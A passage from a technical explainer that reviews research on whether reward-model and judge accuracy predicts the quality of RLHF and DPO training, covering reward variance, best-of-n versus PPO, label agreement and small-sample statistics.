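d = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_z^2}
$$

The same two variances determine the accuracy $A$ on random pairs. Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form, in which $\pi$ is the number 3.14:

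$$
d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(A - \tfrac12)\big)
$$

At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent improvement is real. The share is about 10% at 60% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy.

Under these assumptions, accuracy is all one needs to know, and stricter selection never lowers the true quality, though quality rises more slowly than the score. The best-of-n results did not always follow this pattern. With one reward model as the standard, the true score hardly fell as selection became stricter, but with another it clearly fell for nearly all the substitutes, even at similar levels of accuracy.

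Such a fall requires errors concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, as would happen if the reward model gave higher scores to a particular style. Independent errors can't cause it. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, although Wilson and colleagues found that errors that follow a rule do far more damage than random ones.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to factual questions, and varied the amount of training to get accuracies from 44% to 77%. They then used these reward models and PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models.

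Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give rewards that suit the task better. But the rewards didn't differ consistently. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best model gave higher and more varied rewards for relevance, higher but less varied rewards for factuality, and lower but more varied rewards for completeness.

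The results are weak evidence that high accuracy does harm. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of ten reward models would come first only one time in ten. The final grades also came from other reward models, whose accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71% on the three tasks. The best reward models in the experiment had almost the same accuracies (69%, 77% and 70%), so the grades could easily have failed to show an improvement. The study used a single dataset with 3,853 training examples and one reward-model design, which Chen and colleagues list among its limitations.

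### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the effect of reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of a model's responses to the same prompt are:

$$
\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]
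$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the current model and $\bar r$ is its average score.

Suppose a model writes one of three responses, each with probability 1/3, and two reward models both rank them in the correct order. In the simplest mathematical version of training, each response $y$ has its own parameter, which changes at a rate of $p(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $p(y)$ is the response's probability, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward.

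| | Worst | Middle | Best | Variance | Initial push towards the best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Reward model B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.000067 | 0.0033 |

Both reward models have an accuracy of 100%, but the variance of A's scores is 2,500 times that of B's, and the push towards the best response is 50 times as large with A. B's scores are A's scores divided by 50, plus a constant, so training with B takes 50 times as long to reach the same result if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

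Multiplying B's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Developers often rescale rewards, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But suppose B also gives a score of 0 to gibberish and 1 to brilliant answers, and the language model almost never writes either. Rescaling B's scores to run from 0 to 1 would then change nothing, and the three likely responses would remain only 0.01 apart. The same reward model would have a much higher variance for a language model that often writes gibberish or brilliant answers.

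In practice, training also has to estimate the direction of improvement from a sample of responses. When the variance is low, noise can dominate this estimate, and rescaling increases the noise too. Rescaling did not change the trends in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues.

They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's scores. Reducing the variance by a factor of 2,500 therefore raises the minimum time about 14-fold, and the actual slowdown can be larger, as in the example.

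The theorem covers ordinary language models, but it assumes infinitely small training steps and an exactly known direction of improvement. Two further theorems also assume that each response has its own parameter, so the model learns nothing about one response from another. Under these assumptions, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate reward model gives one good response a much higher score than all the others, which it ranks badly. Another result is that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting model.

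These theorems show that such reward models exist, not that accurate reward models usually make training slow. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it only selects the highest-scoring response, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### Testing variance in practice

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models and treated ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth. Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. A sixth ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together.

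| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% Pythia responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM. In longer training, the true score levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

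After one pass, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a few reward models and one was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

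A second experiment used four public reward models. Training with the highest-variance one raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true scores didn't rise as much. A reward model with high variance can therefore change a model quickly without improving it if its accuracy is low.

### Larger and newer tests

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models with best-of-n on seven benchmarks of maths, code, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' accuracy correlated strongly with the results (0.87).

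Malik and colleagues compared 17 reward models by using them in PPO training. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The worst reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same performance, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. They conclude that reward model accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good performance after PPO.

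Later work supports this difference between best-of-n and PPO. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model did about equally well with best-of-n, but two of them quickly made the language model worse during PPO.

A judge model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When they used each judge to train the same language model, the model kept improving with Qwen3-14B but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B, even though rewards rose steadily in both cases.

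Lai and colleagues then checked the judges' explanations. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave reasons that didn't match the reference explanation for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might correctly select a sympathetic reply but give its bullet points as the reason. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two judges, which differ in other ways. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and assessed whether the judges' reasons matched them.

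In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) extended the work on reward variance by asking which reward errors matter. An error has little effect if the model almost never writes the wrongly scored response. It also usually does little harm if that response scores below the model's average, because training pushes the model away from it anyway.

Some reward errors can help training. Suppose the best response has a true score of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a score of −1. The initial push towards each response is $p(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, which is about 90 times as large for the mediocre response as for the best one, so training on the true scores can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. In simulations with the same three scores, wrongly giving the mediocre response −1 let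 the model go straight to the best one.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design a less strict measure of accuracy. It doesn't count a wrong ordering as an error if all the rejected responses score below the model's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the gain in true score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

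These correlations are lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, perhaps because the 13 reward models varied in more than their number of random errors. Better benchmarks may close part of the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

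### Which lessons apply to fixed pairs?

The argument about reward variance doesn't apply directly to DPO, which doesn't use the size of the scores. In the example with three responses, reward models A and B would both select the best response and reject the worst, so the pairs and the training would be identical. Small differences between scores matter only if the developer filters pairs by them, as LLM-jp-4's developers did by requiring a gap of at least 2 points. In the example, a minimum gap of 0.1 would keep the pair from A but remove the one from B.

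However, ties have a similar effect to low variance. If right responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the variance at a pass rate of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is half the chance that two random responses include one right and one wrong. A prompt that the model always or never answers correctly therefore offers no contrast between right and wrong responses, whether for reinforcement learning or for preference pairs. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that avoid such prompts by filtering out those with very high or very low pass rates, or by sampling prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

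Choosing by a noisy score is also a problem when a labeller picks the highest-scoring of many responses. But when the dataset is fixed, the model being trained can't keep finding new responses that the reward model overrates.

The choice of test responses matters for fixed pairs too. Of the five reward models in the Pythia experiment, the one trained only on UltraFeedback responses was the most accurate on such responses (76.2%) but the least accurate on Pythia's own (58.7%). A reward model's benchmark score could therefore be a poor guide to how well it will label a particular dataset. Measuring reward accuracy on the dataset itself avoids this problem, because the tested responses are the ones used for training.

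Even so, as training goes on, the model may stop writing responses like those. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed pairs with pairs made from fresh responses, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on maths problems and on general prompts. For each maths pair, an answer check identified a right response to select and a wrong one to reject. For general prompts, a reward model selected the highest-scoring response and rejected the lowest-scoring one. The table also includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the scores instead of pairs.

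| Training | Maths: MATH-500 | General prompts: AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, responses from a model refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, responses from the current model | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

All the maths pairs had a strict pair accuracy of 100%, apart from mistakes by the answer check, but fresh responses still added 5 points to the score. The responses didn't have to be completely up to date, since refreshing the model only every 100 updates gave a score of 58.9. On general prompts, the same reward model produced a score 30 points higher with fresh responses than with fixed ones. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also constructs a theoretical case in which DPO does better with fresh responses.

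DPO did about as well as GRPO on maths and better on general prompts, so ignoring the size of the scores doesn't seem to have hurt performance much. Fresh responses reflect the model's current mistakes and give it new examples each time it returns to a prompt. Either or both could explain their advantage, and Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

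## Can a score from maths and code vouch for other preference data?

Many prompts in preference data, such as requests for advice or help with a letter, have no known answer, so developers can't check their labels directly. They can instead test the labeller on maths and code, and trust it with the rest if it does well.

Suppose a judge model selects the right answer in 90% of maths pairs. Trusting its labels on advice requires assuming that it can also recognise the better of two replies to someone who wants to leave a job, where tact and good sense matter and there is no final number to check. Expecting a better model from those labels also requires assuming that accurate labels lead to good training results. Wen and colleagues and Razin and colleagues found that accuracy and training results are only loosely related, even when one can measure the accuracy.

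### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested both assumptions together in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, used nine of the reward models they tested to label training data, and had people vote on the models trained on that data.

One part of the benchmark measures agreement with people, using 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better response. The other part measures correctness, using 2,555 prompts from tests of maths, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 responses, and an answer check marked each one right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right, then drew five pairs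 from each remaining prompt, each with one right and one wrong response. A reward model's score on these pairs is therefore the decided-pair accuracy it would have as a labeller.

For the training data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of which came from Chatbot Arena. Each reward model selected its highest-scoring response and rejected one from a random position in its ranking, which was the same position for all nine reward models. They all ranked the same responses to the same prompts, which makes this a much cleaner comparison of labellers than most. Nine models were then trained with DPO, one on each dataset, and visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on these models and three others.

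| Reward model | Correctness, all five tests | Correctness, maths | Agreement with human votes | Arena score of trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 79% | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 71% | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 73% | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 68% | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 61% | 71% | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 70% | 62.4% | 1176 |
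| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 63% | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 70% | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 65% | 59.3% | 1172 |

The starting model's Arena score was 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about ±10. Four of the nine reward models therefore brought no detectable improvement. The best one added 38 points, enough for the resulting model to win about 55% of votes against the starting model.

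In these figures, the correlation with the Arena score is 0.60 for correctness on all five tests, 0.75 for correctness on maths and 0.71 for agreement with human votes. Frick and colleagues likewise found that maths was the most predictive of the five tests, and that accuracy on human votes predicted the results better than overall correctness did. The human votes had an advantage, though, because most of the training prompts and all of the final votes came from the same website.

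Some measures that sound reasonable predicted almost nothing. Frick and colleagues used each reward model to rank the 20 language models behind the human-preference pairs, then compared the result with the voters' ranking. Skywork-Gemma-27B's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the voters', but it agreed with individual votes less often than any other reward model in the table. Errors on single pairs can cancel out when thousands of pairs are averaged to rank models. In DPO, each pair is a separate training example, which may be why accuracy on pairs was the better predictor.

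### How much can nine models establish?

With few trained models, even two unrelated quantities can have a high correlation by chance. The usual 5% test asks for a correlation so strong, in either direction, that chance alone would produce it only one time in 20. For $n$ models, the correlation has to exceed

$$
r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}
$$

where $t$ is the 5% threshold from Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. For six models, $t$ is 2.78 and $r_{\min}$ is 0.81.

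| Models compared | Correlation needed |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.67 |
| 17 | 0.48 |
| 113 | 0.18 |

The correlation of 0.60 for correctness is below the 0.67 needed for statistical significance with nine models. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so correctness could be a very good predictor or a useless one. Removing a single reward model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation for correctness to 0.33 and the one for human votes from 0.71 to 0.55.

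The correlations for maths and for human votes do pass the test, but Frick and colleagues' main analysis includes 74 correlations, from five measures on each of five correctness tests and seven measures on each of seven categories of human votes. If none of these measures were related to the training results, about four correlations would still pass the test on average. The same caution applies to their overall figure of 0.77 and to the 0.80 they reached by judging each reward model mainly on its weakest categories.

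None of this shows that correctness is a poor predictor. Even if the true correlation were 0.6, an experiment with nine models would have only about a 40% chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 20 models.

The choice of reward models also matters. Frick and colleagues picked popular ones with high scores on RewardBench, and found that these scores correlated negatively with the training results. A test can separate strong reward models from weak ones well and still be useless for ranking the strong ones, because their scores are so close.

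### Later comparisons

Malik and colleagues scored the 17 reward models from their PPO experiment on the same correctness pairs. Calculated from their figures, the correlation between correctness and the PPO results is 0.78, well above the 0.48 needed. But three of the 17 were deliberately made bad by training them on flipped labels, and without those three the correlation is −0.72.

Three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest correctness scores, from 63.7% to 64.6%, but worked badly with the Tülu model that Malik and colleagues were training, so the negative figure doesn't mean that correctness does harm. The nine reward models that suited the Tülu model had correctness scores from 57.5% to 61.6%, and their results hardly differed. In this experiment, then, a correctness score could identify a broken reward model but didn't help in choosing among the decent ones.

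Malik and colleagues got much firmer results with best-of-n, where the reward model only picks a response, and they tested 113 reward models this way. Accuracy on the maths part of their benchmark predicted gains on maths and code tests especially well. It is less clear how well such accuracy predicts gains on unrelated tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher scores gave better best-of-n results, but it tested only maths and code.

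*Personalized RewardBench* covers preferences that have no right answer, since the two responses in each pair differ in how well they suit a particular user. It presents its scores as a faithful predictor of later results, based on rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO across six reward models. With only six models, a rank correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and a random ordering would match the PPO results at least as well as the scores did about one time in four.

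The paper defends its small number of reward models on the grounds that each accuracy is measured on roughly 1,000 pairs, which gives a margin of only about ±3 points. That makes each accuracy more certain, but the correlation is still based on only six reward models, however many pairs each one is tested on.

Judges with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in a way that matters in training. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that agreed with Frick and colleagues' human votes in 65.2% and 65.1% of cases, yet one of them led to a collapse.

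### Do labellers that recognise right answers agree with people?

Frick and colleagues' benchmark also allows a test of the first assumption alone, without any training. They measured correctness and agreement with human votes for 15 combinations of reward models, judge models and judging instructions. The correlation between the two is about 0.50, just below the 0.51 needed for statistical significance with 15 cases. Some cases use the same judge with different instructions, so they aren't fully independent.

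Changing only the instructions lowered the share of pairs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected the right answer from 68% to 59%. Its agreement with human votes fell much less, from 67.3% to 65.3%. A correctness score therefore applies to a judge model together with its instructions, and it no longer applies if a developer rewrites those instructions for open-ended prompts.

Frick and colleagues also included a rule that always prefers the longer response. It agreed with human votes 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models in the training experiment. It scored 46% on the correctness pairs, and only 31% on code. Human votes are the closest thing to a standard for open questions, but a labeller can match many of them without understanding either response.

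### Judges on medical and scientific questions

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judge models on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with criteria for a good response, such as mentioning a particular fact. The judge decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Zhang and colleagues used these rewards to train two small Qwen models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

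They measured the quality of the judgments by their accuracy, whether the judge's written critique supported its verdict, and how stable the verdicts were. One test of stability was whether a verdict stayed the same when the judge was instructed to be strict, neutral or lenient.

They also measured how much the rewards distinguished between responses. If six of eight responses get a reward of 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are ties. If all eight get the same reward, the model can't learn anything from that question.

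They then changed how the judge worked in three separate experiments. In the table, "settings" are combinations of trained model, judge and subject. They gave each trained model two tests.

| Change | Test scores | Accuracy of judgments | Ties between rewards | Same verdict under strict and lenient rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | higher in 10 of 16 | mixed | fewer in 8 of 8 settings | more often in 7 of 8 |
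| Critique after the verdict, instead of before it or none | best in 12 of 16 | best in 5 of 8 | no consistent change | most often in 7 of 8 |
| All criteria judged in one call instead of separately | higher in 6 of 16 | lower in 7 of 8 | more in 7 of 8 | less often in 6 of 8 |

Accuracy and training results diverged most clearly with the change to ratings. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings lowered accuracy in all four settings, but seven of the eight test scores rose. The average change was about 1 point out of 100. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to ratings making finer distinctions between responses, giving the models more to learn from.

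But fewer ties can't explain the benefit of putting the critique last, where higher test scores went with somewhat more accurate judgments. Judging all the criteria together made both accuracy and ties worse, so that experiment can't separate their effects. Only the stability of verdicts under strict and lenient rules moved with the test scores in all three experiments, and maths accuracy doesn't measure that stability. Three experiments are too few to establish a pattern, and some of the differences are weak. A fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 16 tosses about 23% of the time.

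Accuracy also means something different here than on maths problems. Zhang and colleagues had no known answers, so they measured agreement with a majority vote of three larger models. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained models' responses. If it favours a certain kind of response, a judge with the same preference would appear more accurate, and a model trained to score well with that judge would appear better too.

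### Agreement with another reward model

The same difficulty affects the most common way of checking labels without known answers, comparing them with an independent reward model's scores. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did this for five popular preference datasets. The reward model FsfairX scored the selected response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Agreement was higher in the fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because errors in code are easier to spot.

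Djuhera and colleagues describe the other 20% to 30% of pairs as misaligned, but a disagreement between the dataset's labels and the reward model doesn't show which is wrong. For example, the two might disagree on 250 of 1,000 pairs in which one response really is better. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 250 pairs, and they are either both right or both wrong on each of the other 750. If the reward model is right on 800 of the 1,000 pairs, the dataset's labels could be right on as few as 550 or as many as 950.

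One can narrow this range by assuming that the two make their errors independently. If the dataset's labels have accuracy $p$ and the reward model has accuracy $q$, then

$$
\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)
$$

If their mistakes were independent, two labellers that are each 85% accurate would agree on about 75% of pairs. Two that are each 65% accurate, about as good as the better reward models were on Frick and colleagues' human votes, would agree on only 54.5%. To reach 75%, these two would have to be wrong on the same pairs much more often than they would be by chance. High agreement can therefore be a sign of shared mistakes. For example, two labellers that always prefer the longer response would agree on every pair but be right on only 46% of Frick and colleagues' correctness pairs.

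Shared mistakes are likely. FsfairX was trained on a mixture of existing preference datasets, and some of its agreement with the five datasets may come from similar training data. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results with a second reward model, which makes it less likely that FsfairX is unusual but doesn't rule out a preference common to both.

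Many HelpSteer pairs contain two responses with nearly equal scores, and a small difference in taste is enough to reverse their order. Some disagreements therefore don't mean that either ranking is wrong.

Djuhera and colleagues then used the reward model as a filter. They combined the five datasets and kept only pairs on which FsfairX agreed with the label, while also requiring clear prompts and fairly high scores for the selected responses. This gave about 170,000 pairs. They later added 17,000 maths and code pairs, and then 3,000 pairs of reasoning and factual questions with less polished prompts. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks for two models trained with DPO:

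| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO, the best single dataset | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Filtered mixture, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more maths and code, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With more questions, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The first filtered mixture agreed with the reward model much more than TuluDPO did, but beat it by only 0.2 points on Llama and did worse on code, competition maths and instruction following. Adding the other 20,000 pairs raised the average by a further 1.9 points. Agreement with the reward model alone was thus not enough. When Djuhera and colleagues tested the filters for prompt quality, reward and task separately, none was sufficient alone, and they credit the gains to the combination. Surprisingly, though, the last 3,000 pairs improved results on 13 of the 14 benchmarks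 for both Llama and Qwen.

Code-Preference-Pairs had the highest agreement of the five datasets, but training Llama on it left the average score almost unchanged, at 50.16. Its good labels on code did not make up for its lack of other kinds of data. The score on HumanEval, a test of short programs, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, while the score on a set of school science questions fell from 55.0 to 45.1.

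### What a cheap test can rule out

A test on maths and code avoids the circularity of comparing one model's opinion with another's. It doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and a developer can run it on thousands of pairs at little cost. Superficial rules are also less likely to pass it. The rule that prefers longer responses did fairly well on human votes but poorly on the correctness pairs. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for the style of the responses, the human-preference measures became slightly less predictive, while the correctness measures were unaffected.

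Failing a maths or code test is more informative than passing one. A labeller that picks a wrong answer because it is neatly laid out will probably favour neat layout in advice too, since the habit has nothing to do with arithmetic. A labeller that passes may have done so by solving the problem, and that ability is of little use for comparing two letters of condolence.

The worst reward models in the experiments fit this reasoning. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the lowest correctness score of the nine reward models and also agreed least with human votes. The worst of the reward models that Malik and colleagues made deliberately bad scored 40.0% on correctness and 36.2% on human votes, and PPO training with it lowered the trained model's average score from 54.1 to 38.0.

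But a low score in one subject isn't enough to reject a labeller. InternLM2-7B selected the right program in only 44% of code pairs, worse than guessing, yet the model trained on its labels came third of nine in the human vote. Before dropping such a labeller, or trusting one that passed, a developer could ask people to compare a few hundred pairs from the open-ended prompts. With 400 pairs, the margin of error would be about ±5 points, which is small enough to catch a labeller that is guessing but too large to separate similar ones.
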